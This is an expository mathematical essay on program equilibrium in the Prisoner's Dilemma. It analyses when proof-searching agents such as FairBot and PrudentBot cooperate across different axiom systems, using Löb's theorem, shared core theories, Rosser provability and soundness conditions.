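|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot, FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot, DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot, ConsistencyBot | C, D | D, C | D, C |

In the first row, both programs cooperate at level 0, so both cooperate again at level 1, and likewise at every higher level. In the other two rows, the opponent's defection at level 0 is enough to make FairBot defect at every higher level.

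### Opponents that behave alike

Barasz and colleagues call two programs behaviourally equivalent if, for each possible opponent, PA proves that both make the same move against it. By Theorem 4.8, a modal agent X makes the same move against any two behaviourally equivalent opponents Y and Z. PA proves that "Y cooperates with X" holds exactly when "Z cooperates with X" does, so replacing the first sentence with the second inside any box in X's formula does not change X's move.

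CliqueBot fails this test, and so is not a modal agent (Corollary 4.9). If CliqueBot is translated from Python into C++ and the translation still cooperates only with the original Python text, PA proves that the two programs make the same moves. Yet CliqueBot cooperates with itself and defects against the translation. FairBot and CliqueBot also defect against each other, because FairBot's text differs from CliqueBot's.

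Theorem 4.8 protects a program only from opponents that are modal agents. Barasz and colleagues illustrate this with JustBot, which cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with *FairBot*. JustBot behaves identically to FairBot, but it looks for a proof about FairBot's code rather than its own. An opponent that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text will therefore defect against JustBot while JustBot cooperates. A programmer who translates FairBot into another language but leaves the original text inside it has written a JustBot. Each program must therefore refer correctly to its own code, even though its opponent's code can vary freely.

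### Equivalence that is true but not provable

ConsistencyBot shows why the definition of behavioural equivalence requires proof. It uses an oracle to check whether PA proves 0 = 1, and returns D if there is such a proof and C otherwise. Because PA is consistent, ConsistencyBot always cooperates, just as CooperateBot does.

FairBot nevertheless treats the two differently. It cooperates with CooperateBot, because PA proves that CooperateBot always returns C. But PA proves that "ConsistencyBot cooperates" is equivalent to "PA is consistent". A proof in PA that ConsistencyBot cooperates would therefore yield a proof in PA of Con(PA), which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. FairBot finds no proof and defects, so it gets 3 and ConsistencyBot gets 0.

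If an ordinary program halts and returns C after reading FairBot, PA can prove that it does, so the program cannot end up in ConsistencyBot's position. ConsistencyBot cooperates because an unlimited search fails, and no program could finish that search without an oracle. If the search is limited, the program halts and PA can prove its move, though the proof may be too long for an opponent whose search is also limited.

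The same gap can stop two programs from cooperating even when FairBot's rule correctly describes both of them. Barasz and colleagues define a family of programs called WaitFairBot. The simplest member cooperates if and only if PA is consistent and PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. Since PA is consistent, this program cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent will. But PA cannot prove that the program cooperates with anyone, because that would again prove Con(PA). It and FairBot therefore defect against each other. It also defects against an exact copy of itself, which CliqueBot never does.

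Slepnev explained the difference between truth and provability in the comments on *AI cooperation in practice*. One reader argued that if both programs in the harder puzzle failed to find a proof, both would output 0, so each program should notice that their outputs were equal and output 1 instead. Slepnev replied that the reader had confused the two. Someone outside the game may trust both programs' proof checkers and conclude that the outputs match, but neither program can prove that the other's checker is correct.

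Which statements are provable depends on the theory. PA+1 has Con(PA) as an axiom, so it proves in one step that ConsistencyBot cooperates. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 would therefore cooperate with ConsistencyBot.

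## Different axioms: why a shared core theory is enough

Two FairBots that search different theories can treat the same opponent differently, as the ConsistencyBot example shows, so it is not obvious that they will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues stated a condition under which they cooperate in a short remark after their first theorem, but did not write out a proof. The condition requires a shared core theory, which is a third theory, S, that obeys Löb's theorem. Both players' theories must prove everything that S proves, and S must be able to prove that they do.

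### The proof

Let FairBot₁ search for proofs in a theory T₁, and FairBot₂ in a theory T₂. As before, A is the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B is "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". Write □₁X for "T₁ proves X", □₂X for "T₂ proves X" and □_S X for "S proves X". In full, the conditions are:

- Löb's theorem holds for S.
- T₁ and T₂ contain S, and S proves □_S X → □₁X and □_S X → □₂X for every sentence X.
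- S proves A ↔ □₁B and B ↔ □₂A, which describe the two programs.

The proof then takes six lines.

1. S ⊢ □_S(A ∧ B) → (□_S A ∧ □_S B). A proof of "A and B" extends to a proof of either part.
2. S ⊢ □_S B → □₁B, and S ⊢ □_S A → □₂A. S proves that T₁ and T₂ contain it.
3. S ⊢ □₁B → A, and S ⊢ □₂A → B. These follow from the programs' code.
4. S ⊢ □_S(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). Combine lines 1, 2 and 3.
5. S ⊢ A ∧ B. Apply Löb's theorem in S.
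6. T₁ ⊢ B, and T₂ ⊢ A. T₁ and T₂ contain S.

Both searches succeed, so both programs cooperate. Only lines 2 and 6 are new compared with the single-theory proof. Line 2 requires containment to be provable in S, and line 6 requires it to be true. The condition must include both requirements because an unsound S could prove a containment that does not hold.

S appears only in the argument, not in either program. The programmers do not have to agree on S, or even think of it, before they submit their programs.

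None of the six lines requires S, T₁ or T₂ to be sound, or even consistent. If T₁ is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, so FairBot₁ cooperates with every opponent. That is a bad policy for FairBot₁'s owner, but FairBot₂ still finds its proof of A and the two programs still cooperate.

### PA against ZFC

The strangers who chose PA and ZFC cooperate because PA can serve as the shared core. PA contains itself, so we only need to show that ZFC contains it too.

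The language of set theory has one basic symbol, ∈, for "is a member of". It has no 0 and no plus sign, so FairBot_ZFC has to translate A before it can look for a proof. In the standard translation, 0 becomes the empty set and the number after n becomes the set n ∪ {n}. So 1 is {0}, 2 is {0, 1}, and each number is the set of all smaller numbers. The set ω of all numbers is the smallest set that contains 0 and contains n ∪ {n} whenever it contains n. Addition and multiplication become functions on ω, defined in ZFC by the usual recursion. "For every number x" becomes "for every x in ω", while "and", "not" and "if" stay as they are. We write X* for the translation of X. FairBot_ZFC cooperates if and only if ZFC proves A*.

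PA now has to prove that whenever PA proves a sentence X, ZFC proves X*. It can do this by proving that a particular procedure converts any PA proof of X into a ZFC proof of X*. The procedure translates the PA proof line by line, and the logical steps remain valid. PA's axioms become statements about sets, which need their own ZFC proofs. There are only a few basic axioms, so someone can find their proofs once and the procedure can insert them where needed.

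Induction gives infinitely many axioms, but ZFC proves all their translations in the same way. Suppose that 0 has the translated property F*, and that n ∪ {n} has it whenever n does. ZFC's separation axiom gives the set of all members of ω that have F*. This set contains 0 and the successor of each of its members. Since ω is the smallest such set, every number has F*. For each induction axiom, the recipe only has to fill in the formula. The recipe is a simple calculation on strings of symbols, and PA proves by induction on the length of the original proof that the result is always a valid ZFC proof.

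Let A now say that FairBot_PA cooperates with FairBot_ZFC, and B that FairBot_ZFC cooperates with FairBot_PA.

1. PA ⊢ □_PA B → A. This follows from the code of FairBot_PA.
2. PA ⊢ □_ZFC A* → B. This follows from the code of FairBot_ZFC.
3. PA ⊢ □_PA(A ∧ B) → (□_PA A ∧ □_PA B). Split the conjunction.
4. PA ⊢ □_PA A → □_ZFC A*. The recipe converts the proof.
5. PA ⊢ □_PA(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). □_PA B gives A by line 1, and □_PA A gives B by lines 4 and 2.
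6. PA ⊢ A ∧ B. Apply Löb's theorem in PA.
7. PA ⊢ B, so FairBot_PA cooperates.
8. ZFC ⊢ A*, so FairBot_ZFC cooperates. Apply the recipe to the PA proof of A.

In line 2, ZFC is just a list of strings that a program searches, and PA proves what the program does if a certain string turns up. The argument therefore does not require PA to prove that ZFC is consistent or that its theorems about numbers are true, neither of which PA can prove. It also does not use ZFC's extra strength, because a translated PA proof is enough for FairBot_ZFC. The argument would not change if FairBot_ZFC's programmer added axioms to ZFC, provided a computer could still list them.

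### Two theories that contradict each other

Barasz and colleagues gave a stranger example. FairBot₁ searches for proofs in PA + ¬Con(PA), which has the axiom that PA is inconsistent, and FairBot₂ searches for proofs in PA+1, which has the axiom that PA is consistent. The two programs cooperate even though no consistent theory contains both axioms.

PA is again the shared core. No translation is needed here, because a PA proof is already a proof in any theory that adds axioms to PA. PA can prove this, so it proves A ∧ B as before. Each FairBot can find that proof without using the axiom their theories disagree on.

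FairBot₁ also has a shortcut. PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that PA proves a contradiction, so it also proves that PA, and therefore PA+1, proves every sentence. In particular, it proves □₂A, and from FairBot₂'s code it then proves B. This argument does not need Löb's theorem, but it is no evidence for B, since the same steps also prove the false statement that FairBot₂ cooperates with DefectBot. FairBot₂ has no such shortcut. It cooperates because of the proof in PA, which is why B is true.

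### One box for each theory

Logicians have studied pairs of theories since the 1980s, using modal logics with two boxes. Becker (2025), in *Non-Wellfounded and Labelled Sequent Calculi for Bimodal Provability Logics*, describes the smallest of them, called CS after Carlson and Smoryński. In CS, each box obeys the usual laws for a single theory, including Löb's theorem. Two further axioms connect the boxes:

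□₁X → □₂□₁X and □₂X → □₁□₂X.

Both axioms express that either theory can check the other's finished proofs. Becker states the results for theories that prove no false halting statements. This restriction excludes PA + ¬Con(PA), but the reasoning behind the two axioms does not depend on it.

These axioms lead to a second proof of cooperation, which uses Löb's theorem for only one player's theory. In this proof, ⊢ without a theory in front means that T₁ and T₂ both prove the sentence that follows it.

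1. ⊢ □₂A → B. This follows from the code of FairBot₂.
2. ⊢ □₁□₂A → □₁B. T₁ proves line 1, so a proof in T₁ of □₂A extends to a proof of B.
3. ⊢ □₂A → □₁□₂A. This is one of the connecting axioms.
4. ⊢ □₂A → A. Lines 3 and 2 lead from □₂A to □₁B, and FairBot₁'s code leads from there to A.
5. T₂ ⊢ A. Apply Löb's theorem in T₂.
6. T₁ ⊢ B. T₁ proves □₂A by checking the proof in T₂, and then uses line 1.

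This proof requires much less of T₁, which need not obey Löb's theorem. T₁ only has to prove line 1 and every true halting statement, and the rest of the reasoning takes place in T₂. Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction, would be strong enough if its user added line 1 as an axiom.

Another approach is to substitute one program's description into the other's, which gives the single equation A ↔ □₁□₂A. *Proof Theory for Bimodal Provability Logics* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2026) shows that in CS one can solve any equation of the form p ↔ □ᵢφ(p) by replacing the p on the right with a provable sentence ⊤. Here the solution is □₁□₂⊤, which both theories prove.

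Some pairs of theories obey laws beyond those in CS. Becker credits the first law in this table to Smoryński, the second to Beklemishev and the third to Carlson.

| How the theories are related | Additional law | Example of T₁ and T₂ |
|---|---|---|
| T₂ contains T₁ | □₁X → □₂X | PA and any extension of it |
| T₂ is T₁ plus axioms of the form "no number has this checkable property" | □₂X → □₁(□₂⊥ ∨ X) | PA and PA+1 |
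| T₂ proves "if T₁ proves X, then X" for every X | □₂(□₁X → X) | PA and ZF |

Adding the third law to CS gives the logic ER. According to Sierra Miranda and Studer, Montagna discovered ER independently of Carlson. ER contains exactly the laws that hold for PA and ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice). According to Becker, no pair of consistent theories satisfies all of these laws and additional ones. ZFC also proves "if PA proves X, then X" for every arithmetical X, so the same laws hold for PA and ZFC.

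The two FairBots' cooperation follows from CS without these additional laws, so it does not depend on ZFC being stronger than PA, or on either theory containing the other. Programs with more complicated rules might need the additional laws, and a computer can in principle work out what those laws imply, because ER is decidable. For one theory, the calculation goes level by level, as in the earlier table of FairBot's opponents. No class of such simple structures fits ER exactly, and Becker relies on a more general kind that Albert Visser developed. Logicians have classified all the possible logics for one box but have studied only nine for two boxes, where the classification remains wide open.

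### Theories with too little in common

Cooperation fails most clearly when one theory lacks arithmetic. Suppose FairBot₂ searches for proofs in pure logic, using the symbols of arithmetic but no axioms. It can state A but cannot prove it, because 0, + and × could mean anything without axioms. It therefore defects. PA is sound, so it does not prove that FairBot₂ cooperates, and FairBot_PA defects too. A theory of addition alone cannot even state A, because it cannot describe the run of an arbitrary program.

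Cooperation can also fail when both theories have plenty of arithmetic but a program's description of its opponent is badly chosen. Suppose FairBot_PA's description of the opponent's machine includes the clause "nothing runs unless PA is consistent". The description is accurate because PA is consistent, but FairBot_PA must now find a proof of "B and Con(PA)", which PA cannot prove. FairBot_PA therefore defects. If ZFC is sound, FairBot_ZFC finds no proof of A and also defects.

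If FairBot_ZFC uses the odd description instead, it searches for a proof of "A and Con(PA)". ZFC proves Con(PA), so the programs cooperate. The theory of the program that uses the odd description therefore has to prove the two descriptions equivalent. PA, the core theory, only has to prove that ZFC proves the equivalence, not the equivalence itself, and it can do that by checking the ZFC proof.

A translation can even be wrong without preventing cooperation. In *My route to arithmetization*, Feferman recalls that his 1960 paper on describing theories within arithmetic showed that PA + ¬Con(PA) has an interpretation in PA. This translation turns every theorem of PA + ¬Con(PA), including the false sentence ¬Con(PA), into a theorem of PA. A FairBot_PA that used this translation would still cooperate with an ordinary FairBot, because everything PA proves remains provable after translation. But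 the sentences it proved would no longer be reliable statements about its opponent.

### One set of axioms, several descriptions

The sentence □_T X contains a formula that defines the axioms of T. Two formulas can define the same axioms even though PA cannot prove that they do. In that case, T₁ may contain the core even though the core cannot prove that it does, and line 2 of the first proof fails.

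*Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (Henk and Pakhomov, 2016) studies an example. PA is the union of a series of weaker theories, IΣ₁, IΣ₂ and so on, which allow induction for more and more complex formulas. "Slow" PA includes IΣₙ only if a certain computation halts on input n. The computation halts for every n, so slow PA has the same theorems as PA. But the computation takes so long that PA cannot prove it always halts. PA also cannot prove that if slow PA is consistent, then ordinary PA is consistent.

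PA therefore cannot serve as the core for a FairBot that describes its theory in this way. A smaller core, IΣ₁, works because it has finitely many axioms and slow PA proves each of them. To verify that slow PA contains IΣ₁, one checks those few proofs and pastes them in wherever the axioms occur. *The Absorption Law, or How to Kreisel a Hilbert-Bernays-Löb* (Visser, 2018) uses this argument to show that a theory with finitely many axioms has a weakest description, which is provably no stronger than any other description a computer can list. It also shows that a theory that needs infinitely many axioms, such as PA, has no weakest description. A core with finitely many axioms is therefore the better choice when the opponent's description of its axioms might be unusual.

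Feferman found a description of PA's axioms for which no core works. It counts a sentence as an axiom of PA only if the axioms of PA up to that point are consistent. They always are, so the description picks out all of PA's axioms. The described theory is consistent by construction, and PA can prove that it is. In symbols, PA proves ¬△⊥, where △X means "X is provable from the axioms so described". If a core S could prove □_S X → △X for every X, it could prove □_S ⊥ → △⊥. Since △⊥ is refutable, S would prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

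Suppose a FairBot that uses △ plays a copy of itself, and let F be the statement that it cooperates. The code gives F ↔ △F. A provable sentence satisfies this equivalence, but so does a contradiction, because PA proves ¬△⊥. Löb's theorem rules out the contradiction for an ordinary box but not for △, so the equivalence does not determine whether the programs cooperate or defect.

However, the program that uses △ does cooperate with an ordinary FairBot_PA. The second proof still works with △ in place of □₁. This requires that △ satisfy the first two derivability conditions and that PA prove S → △S for every halting statement S. *Finite Kripke models and provability interpretations in quantified modal logic* (2026) lists these properties in a theorem of Feferman's about a class of such descriptions. The proof applies Löb's theorem only to the ordinary box, so one well-behaved description is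 enough for the pair to cooperate, and a shared core is not strictly necessary.

No running program can use Feferman's description of its axioms, because a computer cannot list axioms by a test that involves checking consistency. Feferman proved that the second incompleteness theorem applies to every extension of PA whose axioms a computer can list, and Visser notes that Löb's conditions also hold for these extensions.

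### Searches that stop at the first proof or disproof

A program that does run can cause similar trouble. For example, the variant of FairBot described earlier goes through PA's proofs in order and returns D as soon as it finds a proof that its opponent defects, so its move depends on which kind of proof comes first.

This corresponds to Rosser provability, which J. Barkley Rosser introduced to strengthen Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (Kurahashi, 2019) defines a sentence X as Rosser provable if some number codes a proof of X and no equal or smaller number codes a proof of ¬X. The notation □ᴿX means that X is Rosser provable. If PA is consistent, it never proves both X and ¬X, so a sentence is Rosser provable exactly when it is provable.

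PA nevertheless proves different things about the two notions. Take a sentence X that PA refutes, and let m be the code of a proof of ¬X. PA can prove case by case that no number up to m codes a proof of X. Any proof of X would therefore come after the proof of ¬X and would not count, so PA proves ¬□ᴿX. In particular, it proves ¬□ᴿ⊥, although it cannot prove ¬□⊥.

If this program plays a copy of itself, the sentence F stating that it cooperates satisfies F ↔ □ᴿF. As with Feferman's description, both a provable sentence and a contradiction solve the equation. Kurahashi shows that no version of Rosser provability satisfies both the second and the third derivability conditions, so the usual proof of Löb's theorem does not apply. The second proof of cooperation does not help either, because it would need PA to prove S → □ᴿS for the relevant halting statement S, and no version of Rosser provability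 guarantees this for all halting statements.

F is a Rosser-style version of Henkin's sentence, and whether a theory proves or refutes such a sentence can depend on how proofs are coded and ordered. *Henkin sentences and local reflection principles for Rosser provability* shows that for some versions of Rosser provability, the theory can neither prove nor refute some sentences equivalent to their own Rosser provability. For another version, the theory proves or refutes every such sentence. A proof of F would make both copies cooperate, and a refutation would make both defect. If there were neither, both would search forever. Two programmers who made the same reasonable-looking change to FairBot could therefore lose the guarantee of cooperation even if they both used PA. A fixed limit on proof length also ends the search, but without letting a disproof cut it short.

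### How weak the core may be

The core can be much weaker than PA. Henk and Pakhomov use IΔ₀+Exp, which allows induction only for formulas whose quantifiers have explicit upper limits, and adds the axiom that xʸ exists for all x and y. It has finitely many axioms. PA contains it, and ZFC contains a translation of it. The derivability conditions hold for IΔ₀+Exp and for every extension whose axioms a computer can list, so Löb's theorem applies to them. Two theories that share only IΔ₀+Exp therefore have a usable core.

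The exponentiation axiom matters for real programs. Suppose a FairBot tries the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on until it reaches p, the first that codes the proof it is searching for. A record of the run has at least p entries, so a number that codes the record is roughly 2ᵖ or larger. The core has to prove that this number exists before it can prove that the program halts and cooperates. Visser notes that Löb's conditions hold even in S¹₂, a theory that cannot prove that 2ᵖ always exists. Löb's theorem therefore holds for S¹₂, but the usual argument from "there is a proof" to "the program cooperates" no longer works there.

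An unusual program may need a stronger core. Suppose a FairBot waited for the slow computation of Henk and Pakhomov to finish on input n before it tried the nth candidate. It would still reach every candidate, but PA could not prove that it does, so line 3 of the first proof would not be provable in PA. Both theories have to contain the core, and it has to be strong enough to prove what both programs do.

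Löb's conditions can also be relaxed somewhat. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) shows that Löb's theorem still holds under certain weaker versions of the third condition. But some theories are too weak to serve as the core. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) gives examples of theories that prove their own consistency, using a fixed translation of arithmetic. Löb's theorem cannot hold for a consistent theory of this kind.

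### Cooperation without a core

Barasz and colleagues claimed only that a shared core is enough. The player that uses Feferman's description shows that it is not necessary, and so does a simpler example without unusual descriptions. Let T₁ have no arithmetic and only one axiom, B, which states that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁. The recursion theorem allows B to refer to the program that contains it. FairBot₁ finds a one-line proof of B and cooperates. If FairBot₂ searches PA, it can check FairBot₁'s finished run to prove that FairBot₁ cooperates, so it cooperates too, which makes B true.

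Here FairBot₁'s programmer has done the reasoning in advance, much like a programmer who writes a list of accepted programs. The axiom covers one opponent, so a different FairBot₂ would need a different axiom. With a shared core theory, neither programmer has to anticipate the other's program.

Nobody seems to have published a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Recent work mostly uses one theory for both players. Duclaux and colleagues use a single sound proof system in their computer-checked account. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states the theorem about FairBot only for PA and draws from it the open problem of how long the proofs have to be.

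## What soundness and consistency are needed for

Two FairBots can cooperate through a shared core theory even if one of them uses a theory that proves falsehoods. Both owners do well from that match, but the FairBot with the unsound theory will also meet opponents that defect, and it gets 0 if it cooperates with one of them. A designer therefore has to ask whether FairBot_T is unexploitable, as well as whether it finds partners.

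If T is sound, FairBot_T never cooperates with a program that defects against it. FairBot_T cooperates only if T proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and everything a sound theory proves about programs is true. Duclaux and colleagues proved this for FairBots with a limit on proof length, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

Soundness is a strong assumption, and authors differ on how much of it FairBot needs. Barasz and colleagues assume in their paper that PA is sound. Levine assumes only that PA proves nothing false about the outputs of the programs in the game. In a LessWrong post about the 2014 results, Barasz and colleagues assume only that the theory is consistent. The right assumption depends on the opponents FairBot may face.

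### What the theory needs against each kind of opponent

If T is consistent and contains PA, FairBot_T defects against any opponent that halts and defects. T proves every true halting statement, so it proves that the opponent returns D and therefore does not return C. If T also proved that the opponent cooperates, T would be inconsistent, so FairBot_T cannot find such a proof.

This argument doesn't use soundness. FairBot over PA + ¬Con(PA) is safe against DefectBot, CliqueBot and every other program that halts, because its theory is consistent. An inconsistent T gives no protection, since it proves that DefectBot cooperates. The LessWrong post describes a FairBot that checks proofs only up to a fixed length. If every player has such a limit, every program halts, and consistency is enough for safety.

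By the usual convention, a program that never halts counts as defecting, so T must not prove that such a program returns C. A 1-consistent theory never does, because "this program returns C" is a halting statement and a 1-consistent theory proves no false halting statements.

No condition weaker than 1-consistency guarantees that every program T proves to return C does return C. If T is not 1-consistent, it proves some false statement of the form "there is a number with property F", where a computer can check whether any given number has F. Now suppose a program tries 0, 1, 2 and so on, and returns C at the first number with property F. The program runs forever and so counts as defecting, but T proves that it returns C.

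Barasz and colleagues define players as formulas of arithmetic, so any false sentence X defines a player that ignores its opponent and defects. If T proves X, FairBot_T cooperates with this defector, so T has to be sound when opponents can be arbitrary formulas.

| Possible opponents | What FairBot_T needs in order to be unexploitable |
|---|---|
| All programs that halt | T is consistent |
| All programs, counting endless ones as defecting | T is 1-consistent |
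| All formulas of arithmetic | T is sound |

Modal agents are much simpler than formulas in general. A comment on *Yet More Modal Combat*, a forum post about a relative of FairBot, suggests that against modal agents it is enough that every Δ₂ sentence T proves is true. Δ₂ sentences are a class just above halting statements. The weaker condition of 1-consistency is also enough. Once its opponent is fixed, a modal agent's move is a combination of statements such as "PA proves Y" and their negations. Suppose that T proves a false combination of this kind. The combination can be written as clauses joined by "and", with only "or" inside each clause. At least one clause is then false, and T proves it. Because the clause is false, wherever it contains "PA does not prove Y", PA does prove Y, and T can verify that and remove the part. T therefore proves that PA proves at least one of several sentences,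 when PA proves none of them. A 1-consistent theory does not prove this, because it is a false halting statement.

### Exploiting PA + ¬Con(PA)

To exploit the FairBot whose theory is PA + ¬Con(PA), an opponent needs only a few lines of code. Call it SearchBot.

```
SearchBot(opponent):
    for n = 0, 1, 2, ...:
        if n codes a proof of a contradiction in PA:
            return C
```

SearchBot runs forever, which counts as defecting, but PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that it returns C. FairBot finds that proof and cooperates, so FairBot gets 0 and SearchBot gets 3, even though SearchBot never reads FairBot's code.

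A referee could stop every program after a fixed number of steps and record D for any that had not returned a move. SearchBot's move would then depend on a finite run, and every consistent theory containing PA would prove that the move is D. But this helps only if FairBot searches for a proof about the game as the referee runs it. If FairBot still searches for a proof that SearchBot would eventually return C, it finds one and cooperates.

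SearchBot also shows that mutual cooperation need not be a program equilibrium. The FairBots over PA + ¬Con(PA) and PA+1 cooperate and get 2 each, but the owner of the PA+1 FairBot can get 3 by switching to SearchBot. If ZFC is 1-consistent, FairBot_PA and FairBot_ZFC do form an equilibrium, because neither ever cooperates with a defector and so no program earns more than 2 against either. Duclaux and colleagues give the same argument for two FairBots that share a theory.

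### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. Their deliberately silly example is a person with a cold, who can stay at home or go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it. They argue that many things in the world behave like CooperateBot, and that a program gains nothing by rewarding them.

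Their alternative is PrudentBot, which adds a second condition to FairBot's.

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves that opponent cooperates when it reads PrudentBot
       and PA+1 proves that opponent defects when it reads DefectBot:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

PrudentBot's main theory here is PA, and its check theory is PA+1. CooperateBot fails the check because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets a payoff of 3. PrudentBot cooperates only if its main theory proves that the opponent cooperates, and the check can only make it defect more often, so it is unexploitable whenever a FairBot with the same main theory is.

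PrudentBot's formula refers to a match that is not taking place. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent can provably cooperate with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot only if its formula refers to its opponent's move against a third program (Theorem 4.10). Suppose that the formula of a modal agent X refers only to its opponent's move against X, and that PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. PA can check that proof, so it also proves that FairBot cooperates with X, just as it proves that CooperateBot does. X's formula gives the same result for any two provable sentences, so X cooperates with CooperateBot as well.

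### Why the check theory must be stronger

If PrudentBot used PA for both searches, it would defect against FairBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PA would therefore have to prove that no such proof exists in PA, which would amount to proving its own consistency. Oesterheld explains that if PA were inconsistent, every program of this kind would find the proof it searches for and cooperate with everyone. So nobody can prove that such a program ever defects without assuming that PA is consistent.

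This PrudentBot would also defect against a copy of itself, because the copy's defection against DefectBot depends on the consistency of PA in the same way.

PA+1 has the missing assumption as an axiom. Let P be the sentence "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot" and F the sentence "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot".

1. PA+1 ⊢ FairBot defects against DefectBot. This uses the axiom Con(PA).
2. PA ⊢ □_PA+1(FairBot defects against DefectBot). PA checks the finished proof from line 1.
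3. PA ⊢ □_PA F → P. This follows from PrudentBot's code, because line 2 shows that FairBot passes the check.
4. PA ⊢ □_PA P → F. This follows from FairBot's code.

Lines 3 and 4 have the same form as the two lines that make a pair of FairBots cooperate, so Löb's theorem applies as before. PA only has to prove that PA+1 proves something, not that PA itself is consistent.

### Which FairBots pass the check

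The same reasoning works for other theories. Let PrudentBot have main theory M and check theory K, and let it play FairBot_T. Assume that M and T share a core theory and that K contains PA.

FairBot_T cooperates with DefectBot if and only if T proves that DefectBot cooperates. T also proves that DefectBot defects, so it can prove that DefectBot cooperates only if it is inconsistent. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves that "FairBot_T defects against DefectBot" is equivalent to Con(T). FairBot_T therefore passes the check exactly when K proves Con(T).

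If K proves Con(T), the core theory can check that proof. PrudentBot (M; K) then follows the same rule towards FairBot_T as FairBot_M would, and the two programs cooperate by the shared core argument. If K does not prove Con(T), PrudentBot defects.

The table applies this rule to the standard PrudentBot (PA; PA+1), on the assumption that ZFC is sound.

| Theory T | Sound? | Does PA+1 prove Con(T)? | PrudentBot's move | FairBot_T's move |
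|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| PA+1 | Yes | No | D | D |
| ZFC | Yes | No | D | D |
| PA + ¬Con(PA) | No | Yes | C | C |
| PA+1 + ¬Con(PA+1) | No | No | D | C |

In the second row, PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency. In the third, it would have to prove Con(ZFC), which is even harder, because ZFC proves that PA+1 is consistent. In the fourth, PA+1 does prove that PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, because PA proves that this theory is consistent if PA is, and PA+1 has Con(PA) as an axiom.

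PrudentBot thus defects against two FairBots whose theories are sound and cooperates with one whose theory, PA + ¬Con(PA), proves falsehoods. PrudentBot checks whether its opponent defects against DefectBot, which depends on whether the opponent's theory is consistent. PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, so this FairBot does defect against DefectBot, and PrudentBot loses nothing by cooperating with it. Defecting against the two FairBots with sound theories leaves both players worse off, with 1 each instead of 2.

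In the last row, PrudentBot exploits FairBot_T, though nobody designed it to. Here T is PA+1 + ¬Con(PA+1), which includes the false axiom that PA+1 is inconsistent. T therefore proves that PA+1 proves every statement, including that FairBot_T defects against DefectBot, which is what PrudentBot checks. So T proves that FairBot_T passes the check and that PrudentBot will cooperate if PA proves that FairBot_T does. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that PrudentBot cooperates, so FairBot_T cooperates. But PA+1 is in fact consistent and doesn't prove that FairBot_T defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects and gets 3.

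A 2026 forum discussion, *Is there only one FairBot?*, supports the PA+1 row. It began with a guess that, among modal agents that do not refer to a third program, FairBot is essentially the only unexploitable one that cooperates with itself. One participant replied that this is true for programs whose formulas have no □ inside another □. Every unexploitable formula of that kind is equivalent to ⊥, □⊥, □Q ∧ ¬□⊥ or □Q, where Q means "the opponent cooperates". Of these, only □Q, FairBot's formula, cooperates with itself.

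The guess fails for programs with nested boxes. The reply gives the example □□Q, a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves Q. It also lists FairBot over PA+1 as a counterexample. Both programs cooperate with DefectBot exactly if PA+1 is inconsistent. PrudentBot defects against both, because to cooperate it would need PA+1 to prove its own consistency. The discussion doesn't cover ZFC or the two unsound theories, and the rows for them follow from the rule.

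Another participant described the problem as the difference between being unexploitable and being provably unexploitable. The program □□Q never cooperates with a defector, but PA+1 cannot prove even that □□Q defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot checks only one case of unexploitability, whether the opponent defects against DefectBot, and the opponent fails if the check theory can't prove that it does.

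Barasz and colleagues list as an open problem a program that would cooperate if and only if some theory proved that its opponent both is unexploitable and cooperates with it. This program would treat the unsound FairBot in the fourth row differently. SearchBot exploits that FairBot, so no sound theory proves that this FairBot is unexploitable.

### Other programs that reason by proof

The rule also applies to programs other than FairBots, such as CIMCIC, which Critch and colleagues designed to cooperate if PA proves "if CIMCIC cooperates, then the opponent cooperates". This conditional is easier to prove than the opponent's cooperation alone, but Duclaux and colleagues show that CIMCIC is also unexploitable. When CIMCIC cooperates, PA has proved the conditional and its "if" part is true, so if PA is sound, the opponent cooperates too.

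Oesterheld proved that PrudentBot and CIMCIC cooperate. The proof starts, as with FairBot, from the fact that PA+1 proves that CIMCIC defects against DefectBot.

Suppose CIMCIC uses a theory T in place of PA. DefectBot never cooperates, so against it CIMCIC's conditional amounts to "CIMCIC defects". If T proved that, CIMCIC would cooperate. T would then also prove that CIMCIC cooperates, because this can be verified from the finished run, and so T would be inconsistent. CIMCIC therefore cooperates with DefectBot only if T is inconsistent, as is the case for FairBot_T, so PrudentBot's check theory again has to prove Con(T).

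### Two PrudentBots with different theories

Suppose both designers choose PrudentBot. One program uses PA and checks with PA+1. The other uses ZFC and checks with the corresponding stronger theory, ZFC + Con(ZFC). These two programs defect against each other, even though each cooperates with its own copies, and a FairBot using PA and a FairBot using ZFC cooperate with each other.

The ZFC program needs a proof that the PA program defects against DefectBot. That statement is equivalent to Con(PA), which ZFC + Con(ZFC) proves. The PA program needs a proof that the ZFC program defects against DefectBot, which is equivalent to Con(ZFC). PA + Con(PA) does not prove Con(ZFC), so the PA program defects. If ZFC is sound, it does not prove that the PA program cooperates, so the ZFC program defects too.

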